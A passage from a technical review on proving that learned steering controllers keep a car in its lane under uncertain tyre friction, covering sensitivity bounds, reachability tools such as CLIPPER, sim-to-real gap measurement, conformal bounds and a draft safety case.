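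A small correction can make a proof fail. Suppose an engineer could show only that the margin's sensitivity to friction is at least −0.2 m per unit. Over the 0.45-wide interval, the correction is 0.09 m, more than the 0.04 m margin at μ = 0.55. The proof succeeds if the interval is split at 0.6. The correction is then 0.01 m on the lower part, against the same 0.04 m margin, and 0.08 m on the upper part, against a margin of 0.33 m.

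Testing only the lowest friction value is therefore enough if more friction never reduces the margin, for any friction value or starting state under consideration, and if the outcome has no jumps. This has to hold at every moment of the drive, since the car could leave the lane at any of them. Several ordinary situations break the rule:

- A car close to the inner edge of the lane gains room when friction falls, so its worst case is the highest friction value.
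- The van from an earlier section can lift its inner wheels only when μ is above 0.86.
- A controller that also sets the speed might recognise snow at μ = 0.3 and slow down, but mistake μ = 0.5 for a good road.

If friction varies along the road, each stretch adds a parameter, and lower friction on different stretches can move the car in opposite directions. With the controller from the gradient calculation at μ = 0.6, less grip over the last 33 m moves the car outwards, but less grip just before that moves it inwards. A small drop in friction over only the last 33 m therefore moves the car about 10 percent further out than the same drop along the entire bend.

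### Sampled bounds and guaranteed bounds

The sensitivity bounds are hard to find. Meyer and colleagues offer two methods. The first solves the closed-loop sensitivity equation for a sample of starting states and parameters, then searches for values outside the range found so far. The search can miss the extremes, so the bounds are not guaranteed. The second uses interval arithmetic, replacing each derivative in the equation with an interval that contains all its possible values. These bounds are guaranteed, but they can be loose because interval arithmetic treats related quantities as independent. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, it places x − x between −1 and 1.

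They compared sampled sensitivities with guaranteed bounds on a model of a road that splits in two, with an uncertain but constant inflow of traffic. The sampled sensitivities all kept their signs, and the resulting box had 1.7 times the volume of the true reachable set. (Even the smallest possible box is larger than the set unless the set is itself a box.) With guaranteed bounds, some signs remained uncertain, and the corrections enlarged the box to 5.1 times the true volume. When they extended the network from three road links to eleven, the guaranteed box had 68 times the volume of the sampled one, and they call the guaranteed box too loose for practical use.

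The methods also differ in computing time. For the eleven links, sampling two values per dimension took 4,096 samples and more than 14 minutes, while interval arithmetic took half a second. But interval arithmetic becomes impractical over long periods. For a satellite's 92-minute orbit, it would have needed a series with at least 88,883 terms.

Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, keep the guarantee and limit the looseness by working with short time steps and small sets of starting states. Their program simulates one starting state and finds a rough region that must contain all nearby trajectories for the next time step. It uses the derivatives over that region to bound how fast two trajectories can separate or approach each other, and widens the simulated path accordingly. If the widened path touches an unsafe state, the program splits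 the set of starting states and tries again. They prove that a verdict of "safe" is always correct, and that the program eventually reaches it for any system that keeps some minimum distance from the unsafe states.

### Proofs about the network alone

A neural network adds thousands of operations to these calculations, but specialised programs can bound its output. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 3, its output never exceeds 0.75(z + 1). Bound propagation replaces each neuron with such straight lines above and below its true output, and carries them through the layers to find a range that must contain the network's output. This range may be wider than necessary because the lines are not exact. At z = 0, for example, the upper line gives 0.75 while the neuron gives zero.

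*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) applies this method to four networks that steer from camera images in the driving simulator CARLA. It blends a clear image with one of the same place in fog, at night or in low sun, and bounds the steering change for every strength of the blend. It then averages this change over places along the route and compares the average with a tolerance of 0.84 degrees. At 8.9 m/s, a steering error of that size would use up the car's 0.67 m of room in 1.85 seconds.

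The worst condition was sometimes in the middle of the range. On one road, a network trained only on clear images had an average error of 0.69 times the tolerance in full-strength fog but 1.01 times at 41 percent strength. In low sun, the error was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at 60 percent. Testing only the two ends of a range can therefore miss the worst value, and the same could happen with friction.

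However, the proof does not extend from the network to the car. Ghalan and colleagues chose the 1.85 seconds to fit laps on another road, and averaging lets a steering error in one bend cancel an opposite error in the next. This network left its lane on every lap in both conditions. The laps used full strength, where the average error was within the tolerance, so the failures more likely occurred because the average is an unreliable measure of what the car will do. Ghalan and colleagues instead attribute them to the larger errors at intermediate strengths.

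This result does not depend on friction, so it would be the same for dry asphalt and ice. The network does not receive friction as an input, and the formula for the tolerance assumes that the car turns exactly as the wheels point.

### Proofs about the closed loop

A closed-loop proof follows the car and the controller together. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe the procedure that most tools share, and adding a splitting step gives the following:

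1. Start with the set of all permitted starting states.
2. Bound the network's output over that set.
3. Bound where the car can be one control step later, given those states and commands.
4. Check that the new set contains no unsafe state.
5. Repeat from the new set until the drive ends.
6. If a check fails, split the set into smaller pieces and try again.

A failed check is not a counterexample, because the unsafe state may lie in the part that the bounds added.

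Keeping only the ranges from steps 2 and 3 can make the result useless. Suppose a controller removes 10 percent of the car's position error at each step, and the error starts anywhere within 10 cm of zero. After 20 steps, the error is at most 1.2 cm. But a program that stores only the ranges of errors and corrections has to allow for a correction in the wrong direction, so its error bound grows by 10 percent a step and reaches 67 cm. More precise tools keep formulas that link each later state to the starting state, which takes more computation.

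*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) uses boxes but keeps some of these links. The method doubles the number of state variables, using half for the lower bounds and half for the upper bounds, so that one simulation gives a box guaranteed to contain every reachable state. This is fast enough to repeat for many small pieces of the starting set.

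### Friction as a state that never changes

To cover a range of friction, an engineer can add μ to the car's state x and set its rate of change to zero:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ \mu \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} f(x, \pi(x), \mu) \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x(0) \in X_0, \quad \mu(0) \in [0.55,\, 1.0]$$

Any tool that accepts a set of starting states can then handle unknown friction without a new algorithm. It can also split the friction range like any other range. Each piece stays valid for the whole drive because μ never changes.

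Treating friction as an extra state loosens the bounds. A box contains every combination of position and friction, including a car that has drifted far outwards despite full grip. In Fan and Mitra's method, the difference in friction between two drives stays constant, so the bound on their separation keeps growing even if the controller is stable. Splitting the friction interval into narrow slices reduces both problems.

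This formulation covers every constant friction value but not friction that changes during the drive. To cover a road where friction varies from place to place, an engineer can treat friction as a disturbance that may take any value in its range at any moment. Jafarpour and colleagues' method allows this. The resulting proof would also cover constant friction, but it is harder to obtain because it must hold for changes far more abrupt than those on most roads.

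Controllers with memory need more state variables. If a network receives the last 0.4 seconds of speed, yaw rate and steering angle at ten readings a second, the stored readings add 12 variables.

### What current tools can prove

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that links the network and the equations of motion for all time steps in one calculation. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the input range of a neuron or the range of a state variable. It can split a state variable's range at the start of the drive or partway through. Splitting a ReLU neuron's input range at zero removes that neuron's error, because the ReLU function is a straight line on each side.

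They tested CLIPPER and five competitors on 12 standard problems. The stated requirement does not hold in four of these, so a tool could prove at most eight. The table also gives the computing time for two car problems. In one, a car follows another that brakes, and in the other, a car has to reach a target position. A dash means the tool found no proof.

| Tool | Problems proved | Car following | Reaching a target |
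|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 6 of 8 | 0.5 s | 79 s |
| CORA | 5 of 8 | 60 s | 13 s |
| immrax | 3 of 8 | 10 s | – |
| OvertPoly | 3 of 8 | 12 s | 3,941 s |
| OVERTVerify | 3 of 8 | 111 s | 16,348 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 1 of 8 | – | – |

No tool found a proof for the remaining two problems, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. CLIPPER reports its results as boxes, which fit poorly when the set of possible states rotates. Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CORA was faster on the problems in which a vehicle turns. A car going around a bend could cause the same difficulty.

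None of the benchmark systems includes tyre friction or saturation. The car that follows another drives in a straight line, with air drag as its only resistance. The other car turns at whatever rate the network commands, at any speed. All the proofs use equations that advance in fixed time steps, of 0.1 and 0.2 seconds for the two cars, and do not cover the motion between steps.

CLIPPER might still handle a friction problem. It encloses nonlinear functions of several variables between simple surfaces, and the brush formula is a nonlinear function of slip and friction. A single-track car in a lane has about five state variables including friction, and CLIPPER solved problems with six. It is not known whether its bounds would stay tight enough near saturation, where small changes in the car's state have large effects.

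### Recent work with uncertain grip

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a car in a single lane avoids collisions with the cars ahead and behind, for a trip of any length. The proof allows the brake force and reaction time to vary. Since friction limits braking, a range of brake forces can represent a range of friction values. However, the proof does not cover steering.

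Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, verify a fixed controller whose sensors make errors. For a neural network, they bound the possible commands in each state and assume the worst of them, so the result can be too pessimistic but not too optimistic. In one example, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s. The model assumes that the aircraft turns at the commanded rate and omits tyre forces.

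In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) model both saturating brush tyres and friction, which they treat as a constant state between 0.4 and 2.0. They trained a neural network to estimate, for each state of the car, whether some command could still keep it between the track boundaries for the next 12 seconds. A safety filter uses this estimate to override a driver or controller when necessary. On a full-size car near its grip limit, the filter kept the car's centre of gravity within the boundaries in every session. But they call the learned safe set uncertified because it is an approximation. The set also describes what a good controller could do, so it cannot show that a particular steering network is safe without the filter.

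A filter also depends on the friction value it is given. In the highway test of *Policy Library CBF* (2026), friction drops from 1.0 to 0.25 on a patch of black ice, and the filter receives the new value only once the car is on the ice. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) describes a lane-keeping method that uses measurements to update a probability distribution for μ. The method controls the probability of staying safe, which can be high even if failure is certain at a few friction values.

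None of these studies proves that a given learned steering controller keeps a car with saturating tyres in its lane for every friction value in an interval. Showing that saturation never occurs can make such a proof easier. The planning method in *REFINE* (2022) assumes that the tyres stay in their linear range, computes the reachable sets, and then checks that the slip in those sets stays within that range. With the capped linear tyre and a controller that does not observe friction, the same check would cover many friction values at once. If no tyre in the reachable set needs a force greater than 0.54 times its load, the proof holds for every μ from 0.54 upwards. A proof for a brush tyre would still need a sensitivity bound.

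### A verified controller on a real car

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) was an early test of how well a closed-loop proof holds for a physical car. A neural network steered a small racing car round a right-angled corner in a hallway, using distance measurements from a laser scanner. The car could start anywhere in a 20 cm wide strip and had to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds.

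Verisig proved 7 of 12 trained networks safe when they used 21 laser rays. It had to divide the strip into pieces 2 to 5 mm wide, and each piece took one to two and a half hours on average. With 41 rays, the proof for one network was nearly complete, but 2 of its 100 pieces did not finish within 24 hours. No proof succeeded with 61 rays, and the real scanner has 1,081. Bounding the network took only about a tenth of the time, and bounding the car's motion and the laser measurements took most of the rest.

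Ivanov and colleagues model the car without tyre forces and set its slip angle to zero, which they justify by its low speed of about 2.4 m/s. At that speed and the largest steering angle, 15 degrees, a real car would need a friction coefficient of about 0.35 to make the turn, but the simulated car makes it whatever the friction.

They then drove the real car ten times with each of the 12 networks. With most reflective surfaces in the hallway covered, 64 of the 70 runs with verified networks ended without a crash, as did 45 of the 50 runs with the other networks. In the unmodified hallway, these numbers fell to 47 and 29. Two of the verified networks crashed in 18 of their 20 runs there. The proofs had assumed correct measurements, but the crashes happened because laser rays bounced off shiny surfaces and the scanner reported open space where there was a wall.

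## The gap between the simulated and the real road

Ivanov and colleagues' proofs covered only a simulated car, so the real car's crashes in their hallway did not contradict the proofs. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the real vehicle does. Gradients, sweeps, counterexamples and proofs all describe the simulator, and how well they apply to a real road depends on this gap.

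### Where the gap comes from

Suppose the simulated car follows the 80 m bend at 20 m/s as planned, but the real car runs 20 cm wider. Very different errors could explain this:

| Kind of error | Example on the bend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter value | The simulator uses μ = 0.8 and the road has 0.7 | Measure friction better |
| Wrong equation | The simulated tyre force has no upper limit | Use another tyre model |
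| Missing condition | The road tilts outwards and the simulated road is flat | Add the condition |
| Sensing or actuation error | The camera misplaces the lane by 10 cm, or the wheels respond late | Model the sensors and the steering motor |

Engineers can guard against a wrong parameter value by simulating a range of values. Westny, Olofsson and Frisk (2023), in *Uncertainties in Robust Planning and Control of Autonomous Tractor-Trailer Vehicles*, did this for a lorry whose trailer has an uncertain mass, centre of gravity, resistance to rotation and tyre stiffness. They varied these values by up to 15 percent in 100 combinations and replayed the same commands with each combination. In a tightening curve at 45 km/h, the predicted position of the trailer changed by up to about 0.5 m. The trailer's roll angle went well past the rollover threshold of about 4 degrees, which was a bigger problem.

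Varying a model's parameters over a range does not correct an error in its equations. The lorry's tyre model is linear and has no friction limit, so none of the 100 combinations could show the trailer sliding. Westny and colleagues justify the linear model by noting that lorry tyres behave more linearly than car tyres. They also fitted their model to another simulator, so its error relative to a real lorry is unknown.

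### How a fitted friction value can hide a wrong equation

Adjusting the friction coefficient until a simulated drive matches a recorded one can give the wrong friction value if the simulator's tyre model is wrong. Suppose the real tyre follows the brush model with μ = 1.0 and a stiffness of 20F_z per radian. The simulator uses F = 20μF_zα, in which friction only scales the stiffness, as in the model car of Gonultas and colleagues. The last column gives the friction value that makes the simulated slip angle match the real one.

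| Sideways acceleration | Real slip angle | Fitted friction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 0.63° | 0.93 |
| 5 m/s² | 1.82° | 0.80 |
| 7 m/s² | 2.93° | 0.70 |

Each fit matches its own drive exactly, and 0.80 is a believable value for dry asphalt. An engineer who fitted only the drive at 5 m/s² would have no reason to suspect the tyre model. But the simulated car would stay on the 80 m bend at any speed, while the real car runs off it above 28 m/s.

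The error shows up only when the engineer compares several drives and sees that the fitted friction changes even though the road does not. It is therefore better to fit the model on some drives and test it on harder ones.

### The same drive with a different gradient

The fitted model also overstates how sensitive the slip angle is to friction. At a fixed force, its slip angle is proportional to 1/μ, so the derivative with respect to μ is −1.82/0.80, or −2.3 degrees per unit of μ. The real tyre's derivative is −0.53, so the simulated car is about four times as sensitive to friction as the real one, even though both take the bend at the same slip angle.

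In principle the mismatch can be arbitrarily hard to see. Take any margin M(μ) and add a small, fast ripple:

$$\tilde M(\mu) = M(\mu) + \varepsilon \sin\frac{\mu}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \frac{d\tilde M}{d\mu} = \frac{dM}{d\mu} + \cos\frac{\mu}{\varepsilon}$$

The two margins never differ by more than ε, but their derivatives can differ by 1 m per unit, however small ε is. With ε = 1 mm, no road test could distinguish the margins. The controller from the previous section has a margin gradient of 0.46 m per unit at μ = 1.0, so an error of 1 m per unit could reverse its sign. Although the sine wave is artificial, fixed time steps and interpolated tyre tables can produce small ripples in a simulator.

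Comparing friction values that are further apart avoids most of this problem. If each margin is accurate to within ε, the slope between two friction values is wrong by at most 2ε divided by the distance between them. If ε is 1 mm and the values are 0.1 apart, the error is at most 0.02 m per unit of friction.

A bound on the derivative itself requires an assumption about smoothness. If the error in the margin has a second derivative of at most K, then away from the ends of the friction range

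$$\left|\frac{d\tilde M}{d\mu} - \frac{dM}{d\mu}\right| \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon K}$$

With ε = 1 mm and K = 10 m per unit of μ squared, the gradient is wrong by at most 0.14 m per unit. For the ripple, K is 1/ε, so the bound stays at √2 however small ε is. The engineer has to justify K from the physics, because comparing margins at a few friction values does not determine it.

### How model errors grow during a drive

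Let the simulated car and its controller follow ẋ = f(x), and suppose the real car's rate of change differs from f by at most δ. Let L be a constant such that f changes by at most L times the distance between any two states. If the two cars start a distance e₀ apart, the standard bound, known as Grönwall's inequality, is

$$\|x_{\text{real}}(t) - x_{\text{sim}}(t)\| \;\le\; e_0\,e^{Lt} + \frac{\delta}{L}\left(e^{Lt} - 1\right)$$

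With e₀ = 0, L = 2 per second and δ = 0.05 m/s, the bound is 0.16 m after one second, 1.3 m after two and 75 m after four. This bound is far too pessimistic for a car that keeps its lane well, because the formula assumes that every deviation grows as fast as L allows. If the closed loop instead shrinks deviations at a rate of λ per second, the error never exceeds δ/λ, which is 5 cm for λ = 1. Near saturation, more steering adds little force and λ falls, so the same error in the equations can cause a larger deviation on a slippery road.

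The sensitivity equation has a similar bound, but that bound also depends on the errors in the derivatives ∂f/∂x and ∂f/∂μ. These errors can be large even when δ is tiny, as the ripple shows.

### Testing a sensitivity on a real road

Engineers can use a recording made at one friction level to confirm a simulated trajectory at that level, but not to confirm how the simulated trajectory changes with friction. For that, they need to test the same car and controller on a real road, at the same speed and along the same path, on at least two surfaces with different, measured friction. They can then compare the difference between the real outcomes with the difference the simulator predicted.

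Such tests need many runs. The controller from the gradient calculations should settle about 9 cm further out at μ = 0.55 than at μ = 0.65. If the car's position varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 5 cm, it takes 59 runs on each surface to measure that difference to within 20 percent at 95 percent confidence. Errors in the friction values matter as much. If each value has a standard error of 0.02, their difference of 0.10 has a standard error of 28 percent, and the sensitivity has the same percentage error. Using surfaces that differ more in friction reduces both problems, but the test then measures an average slope over a wide range of friction.

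When comparing surfaces with different grip, everything else has to stay the same. Covering the tyres with tape or film is a cheap way to lower their grip, but it may also change their stiffness. Tyres warm up during driving, so it is better to alternate between the surfaces than to finish all the runs on one before starting the other.

### What validation studies have compared

Published studies mostly validate trajectories at a single friction level. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026) measured how a simulator's level of detail affects how well a motion controller appears to perform. They compared simulations with one real lap by an autonomous race car at Monza in June 2023, with speeds up to 267 km/h and sideways accelerations up to 15 m/s². They ran the same control software along the same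 planned path 30 times in a vehicle model with 35 state variables, and 30 times in each of seven altered versions of it. The table shows how far the car's largest path error, averaged over the simulated runs, was from its value on the real lap.

| Vehicle model | Difference from the real lap |
|---|---|
| Full model | about 0.1 m |
| 10 percent less downforce | about 0.1 m |
| No delay in the actuators | about 0.1 m |
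| No shift of load between wheels | about 0.2 m |
| Basic Magic Formula, linear tyres or single-track model | 0.3–0.4 m |

The differences in the bottom row exceed 40 percent of the real value. Nearly all the versions made the controller look better than it was. Only the version with 10 percent less grip and tyre stiffness tended to predict larger path errors than the real car's.

The comparison somewhat favours the full model, because Sagmeister and colleagues fitted its tyre parameters to recorded driving and did not refit the simplified versions. They could reduce the largest error, but only by making the fit over the rest of the lap disproportionately worse. They suspect that this error has a local cause, such as wind or dirt on the track. If so, adjusting the tyre parameters to reduce it would have hidden the model's omission of that condition.

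They also simulated the lap at speeds for which no real laps existed, so they compared each version with the full model instead. In the hardest cornering, the 10 percent loss of grip and stiffness had more than 18 times the effect of any simplification. Their measure squares the differences in path, so this is roughly a factor of four in distance. In gentle driving, the version with less grip matched the full model best. A simulator whose friction value is 10 percent wrong can therefore pass validation in gentle driving, and that error can outweigh all the others at the limit of grip.

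Comparing two simulators is much cheaper than using a real car. In *MultiDrive*, Kaufeld, Moller and colleagues (2025) ran one motion planner in two simulators. CommonRoad is two-dimensional and makes the car follow its plan exactly, while BeamNG.tech simulates the vehicle's physics in three dimensions. Over 78 scenarios, a run took an average of 14 seconds in CommonRoad and 182 seconds in BeamNG.tech. The sideways difference between the car's paths in the two simulators grew as turns became sharper. In a further test, the shape of the road affected this difference more than whether the vehicle was a touring car, an off-road vehicle or a small city car.

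This supports using the fast simulator to search for difficult drives and the detailed one to replay them. It is weak evidence about the gap between simulation and the real road, because no real car was used. All drives started from a standstill, and in the one whose speeds Kaufeld and colleagues plot, the car did not exceed about 5 m/s. At that speed, even a bend with a 10 m radius needs a friction coefficient of only about 0.25.

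In an older study, *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) did use a physical car, comparing a 1:16-scale model with its simulated twin. They tested three designs of neural network that steer from camera images. The distributions of steering commands were statistically indistinguishable in the two settings, but those of the car's position across the lane were not. Possible causes include noisier real images and the delay between a command and the car's response, which their simulator lacked. They also trained separate networks for the simulated and physical tracks, so part of the difference may come from training.

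They then added noise, blur, artificial weather and similar effects to the camera images. Failures were more severe on the physical car, by 37, 29 and 2 percent for the three designs. Images altered on purpose to mislead the network had the opposite result. One design failed in 8 of 12 simulated runs with such images and in none of 12 physical runs. A simulator can thus understate the effect of one kind of disturbance and overstate the effect of another, so no single correction factor would fix both. The cars drove at 1.4 m/s at most, so the study provides almost no evidence about tyre friction.

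### A vehicle model refitted to its controller

The size of the gap also depends on how the controller drives. For example, in Wang and colleagues' control-in-the-loop system of October 2026, a network turns camera and laser-scanner data into a route and a target speed, and then into throttle, brake and steering commands. During training, a differentiable vehicle model predicts the resulting motion, and the network learns from the difference between this motion and an expert's. The network therefore adapts to the vehicle model, including the model's errors.

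They identified the vehicle model in three stages, each of which kept the earlier values fixed:

1. The vehicle's specification gave the mass, the dimensions and the steering range.
2. Tests with constant commands, sudden steps and coasting gave the response of the throttle and brakes and the speed of the steering.
3. Sudden and oscillating steering movements gave the yaw inertia, the tyre stiffness and the limit of the sideways force.

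After training a first controller with this model, Wang and colleagues replayed its commands through the model and found that the predicted speed was systematically too high. The identification tests had held the pedals at a few fixed levels and hardly covered the smooth, moderate throttle and varied braking that the controller used. The researchers call this policy-induced model shift. They corrected 12 parameters in the model of the engine and brakes (for example, they reduced the brake lag from 0.15 to 0.05 seconds) and trained the final controller with the corrected model.

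The correction removed most of the speed error, but its benefit to driving is less certain. On 52 difficult routes, a controller trained without the correction scored 3.0 points lower on a 100-point scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 11.7 points lower to 6.3 higher.

The "measured" vehicle was a simulated car in CARLA, and Wang and colleagues leave real vehicles to future work. The refit also did not change the model's sideways motion. The fitted limits on sideways force are 2.40 times the load at the front and 2.65 times at the rear, more than twice the friction of ordinary dry asphalt. With a coefficient of 2.40, a car could take the 80 m bend at 43 m/s. The steering tests that Wang and colleagues plot reach a sideways acceleration of about 6 m/s², only a quarter of what that coefficient allows, so they constrain the fitted limits weakly.

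To prepare the controller for slippery roads, they multiplied these limits during training by random factors between 0.4 and 1. But even the lowest factor gives 0.4 × 2.40 = 0.96, which still corresponds to a good dry road. They describe friction as a negative result for another reason: it can be inferred from speed and yaw rate only in the brief moments when the tyres saturate, so the program that estimates disturbances during the drive cannot correct for it.

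### Putting a bound on the gap

Engineers can allow for the gap by keeping every set of parameters that fits the recorded drives, not only the best one. For example, a slip angle of 2.02 degrees at 5 m/s² fits a brush tyre with μ = 1.0 and a stiffness of 18F_z, but also one with μ = 0.76 and a stiffness of 20F_z. With both sets kept, the highest speed on the 80 m bend could be anywhere from 24.4 to 28.0 m/s. Recording harder cornering would narrow this range. If the equations are wrong, however, it may be that none of the sets describes the real car.

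Adding a disturbance to the model can cover wrong equations too. At each time step, the simulated car moves to

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) + d_k, \qquad \|d_k\| \le \Lambda$$

If a controller is safe for every disturbance of size up to Λ, and the real car never differs from the model by more than Λ in one step, the controller is safe on the real car. Λ must be large enough for this guarantee to hold on the real car, but small enough that some controller can pass.

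In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) bring the real robot to a random state, give it a random command, and measure the difference between its next state and the model's. They repeat this N times and set Λ to the largest difference. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new difference from the same distribution stays within Λ with probability at least 1 − ε. This is because, if more than a fraction ε of all differences were larger than Λ, the probability that N independent samples included none of them would be below (1 − ε)^N.

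For small wheeled robots, 600 samples gave a bound of Λ = 0.198, which covers at least 99.5 percent of the differences between simulation and reality with 95 percent confidence. For a four-legged robot, 100 samples gave a bound that covers 97 percent. Akella and colleagues then chose controllers that performed well in simulation under random disturbances up to the size of these bounds. The real robots reached their goals without a collision in all further random tests, 40 on the wheeled robots and 10 on the four-legged one. These results are encouraging, but the tests were few. Ten successes in ten tests are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

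A bound for single steps is also much weaker over a whole drive. If it fails in 0.5 percent of steps, it could fail at least once in up to 30 percent of 60-step drives. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) makes the same point about predictions with a separate bound at each step. Their errors can be correlated over time, so a guarantee for the whole trajectory requires adding up the failure probabilities or using a bound built for whole trajectories.

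A single Λ is also wasteful because a car's model error is small in gentle driving and large near the grip limit. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) let the bound vary with the state and the command. An earlier version of this approach ignored randomness. When they repeated one of its examples 1,000 times in a simulator with random effects, the robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs. Their new method runs each combination of state and command many times and bounds the difference between the model and the average outcome, with an allowance for the limited number of runs. It still compares a simple model with a detailed simulator, which they assume is close to reality.

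Conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, can bound the gap for whole drives directly. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, use it to estimate the distance between the trajectories of two systems. They show that if the distance is small and one system meets a requirement, the other nearly meets it. For a steering controller, the safety margin is enough. For each of n paired drives, compute how much the simulator overstated it:

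$$R_i = M_i^{\text{sim}} - M_i^{\text{real}}$$

Sort these values and let q be number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉ from the smallest. Then, for the next drive,

$$P\left(M^{\text{real}} \ge M^{\text{sim}} - q\right) \ge 1 - a$$

This works because a new drive of the same kind is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values. For a 95 percent guarantee (a = 0.05), 19 paired drives are enough, and q is the largest of their values. The 95 percent is an average over all the sets of 19 drives the engineer might have made. To be 95 percent confident that the bound from a single set covers 95 percent of future drives, the engineer needs 59 drives, according to the formula of Akella and colleagues.

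### Subtracting the gap from a simulated margin

The controller from the previous section was proved safe in simulation on the 80 m bend at 20 m/s for every μ from 0.55 to 1.0. Suppose a team drives the real car round the bend 19 times on surfaces drawn from this range, measures the friction each time and simulates the same drives. In the worst case, the real margin is 0.25 m smaller than the simulated one, so q = 0.25 m.

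| μ | Simulated margin | Margin minus 0.25 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.81 m | 0.56 m |
| 0.76 | 0.67 m | 0.42 m |
| 0.64 | 0.46 m | 0.21 m |
| 0.57 | 0.18 m | −0.07 m |

The corrected margin reaches zero at about μ = 0.58. Below that friction, the simulation no longer shows that the real car would stay in its lane, but the negative value at μ = 0.57 does not mean that the car would leave it.

Even above 0.58, the table understates the risk on slippery surfaces. The 95 percent applies to the next drive from the same mix of surfaces, not to each friction value separately. If 5 percent of drives have μ below 0.6, the bound could fail on every one of them. It is also most likely to fail on those drives, because the same measurement error changes the simulated margin more at low friction. Measuring 0.92 on a surface with 0.90 makes the margin about 1 cm too large, while measuring 0.57 on a surface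 with 0.55 makes it 14 cm too large. The team should therefore calculate a separate bound for low-friction drives, from enough paired runs at low friction.

### Why dry-road tests do not cover ice

All these statistical bounds require the new drive to come from the same source as the old ones. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025), which uses conformal prediction to verify a neural controller, states explicitly that the starting states and disturbances must come independently from fixed distributions. This condition fails if the paired runs are on dry asphalt and the new drive is on ice, because the icy drive is no longer equally likely to take any rank.

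On a dry road, the simulator with unlimited tyre force and a fitted friction of 0.80 exactly matches the real car on the 80 m bend at 20 m/s. A thousand paired drives there would give a bound of almost zero, apart from measurement noise. On ice with μ = 0.2, the same simulator predicts that the car holds the bend at a slip angle of 7.3 degrees, but the real car leaves its lane. More dry-road data would only make the engineer more confident in a bound that is wrong on ice.

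The team needs at least 19 paired runs on ice to compute a separate 95 percent bound for ice. If it only mixes a few icy drives into the other data, the combined bound could still fail on every one of them. The team could do the ice runs on a wide, flat test area with a virtual lane, where the car can slide without hitting anything.

A method from November 2026 does not need an accurate simulator, but it does need data from the road where the controller will be used. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, start with a controller already known to be safe and record its drives there. They then weight each drive by how much more or less likely a new controller trained in simulation would have been to give the same commands. This gives an upper bound on the new controller's average penalty (such as time spent close to the lane edge) before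 it has driven on a real road. A poor simulator does not weaken this guarantee, although the method may then need more real data. However many times the controller is updated, the probability that any deployed version exceeds the penalty limit stays below a chosen value.

The old controller has to vary its commands at random, because if it always chose the same steering angle in a given situation, its drives would provide no evidence about other angles. If it had driven only on dry roads, its data could be used to certify the new controller only for dry roads. A controller can also meet a limit on average cost and still have a rare, severe failure. Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three benchmarks in which the "real" environment was also a simulation.

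## Using sensitivity results in a safety case

Engineers can use a gradient to decide which assumptions to examine, where to test, and what the car should monitor while it drives, but a gradient cannot prove the safety case's claim about real driving.

### Drafting the claim

Suppose a developer wants to claim that the car stays in its 3.5 m lane on bends with a radius of at least 80 m, at up to 18 m/s, whenever the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.5. No car can take the 80 m bend faster than 19.8 m/s at that friction, so the claim leaves a margin of 1.8 m/s. The controller is again the simple one that steers for μ = 1.0 and corrects for outward drift. In a real safety case, a neural network would replace it.

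At μ = 0.5 and 18 m/s, the simulated car settles with a margin of 0.41 m. The engineer runs gradient queries at this point for several quantities that could differ from their assumed values, then simulates each error to check the predictions.

| Error | Loss predicted by the gradient | Simulated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres 10 percent less stiff | 0.17 m | 0.18 m |
| Speed 0.5 m/s too high | 0.10 m | 0.12 m |
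| Lane position wrong by 10 cm | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Friction 0.05 lower | 0.17 m | 0.25 m |

The ranking would be different again on a dry road (μ = 1.0), where the stiffness error would reduce the margin about ten times as much as the friction error would.

The first three errors can occur together on a road that meets the claim. Simulating all three at once gives a margin of −0.01 m, so the claim fails even without allowing for the sim-to-real gap. Lowering the permitted speed to 16 m/s raises this worst-case margin to 0.38 m. If track tests show that the simulator overstates the margin by up to 0.25 m, at least 0.13 m remains. The developer therefore revises the claim to 16 m/s. At that speed, the car uses 65 percent of its grip when μ = 0.5.

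### The argument for the revised claim

The revised claim depends on four assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Friction is at least 0.5 | Monitoring during the drive | A slippery bend that the car recognises late or not at all |
| The simulated car stays in its lane with all the listed errors | Sweep, failure search and proof | A failure between tested values, or a larger error |
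| The real margin is at most 0.25 m smaller | Paired track and simulator drives | Tyres, loads or surfaces unlike those on the track |
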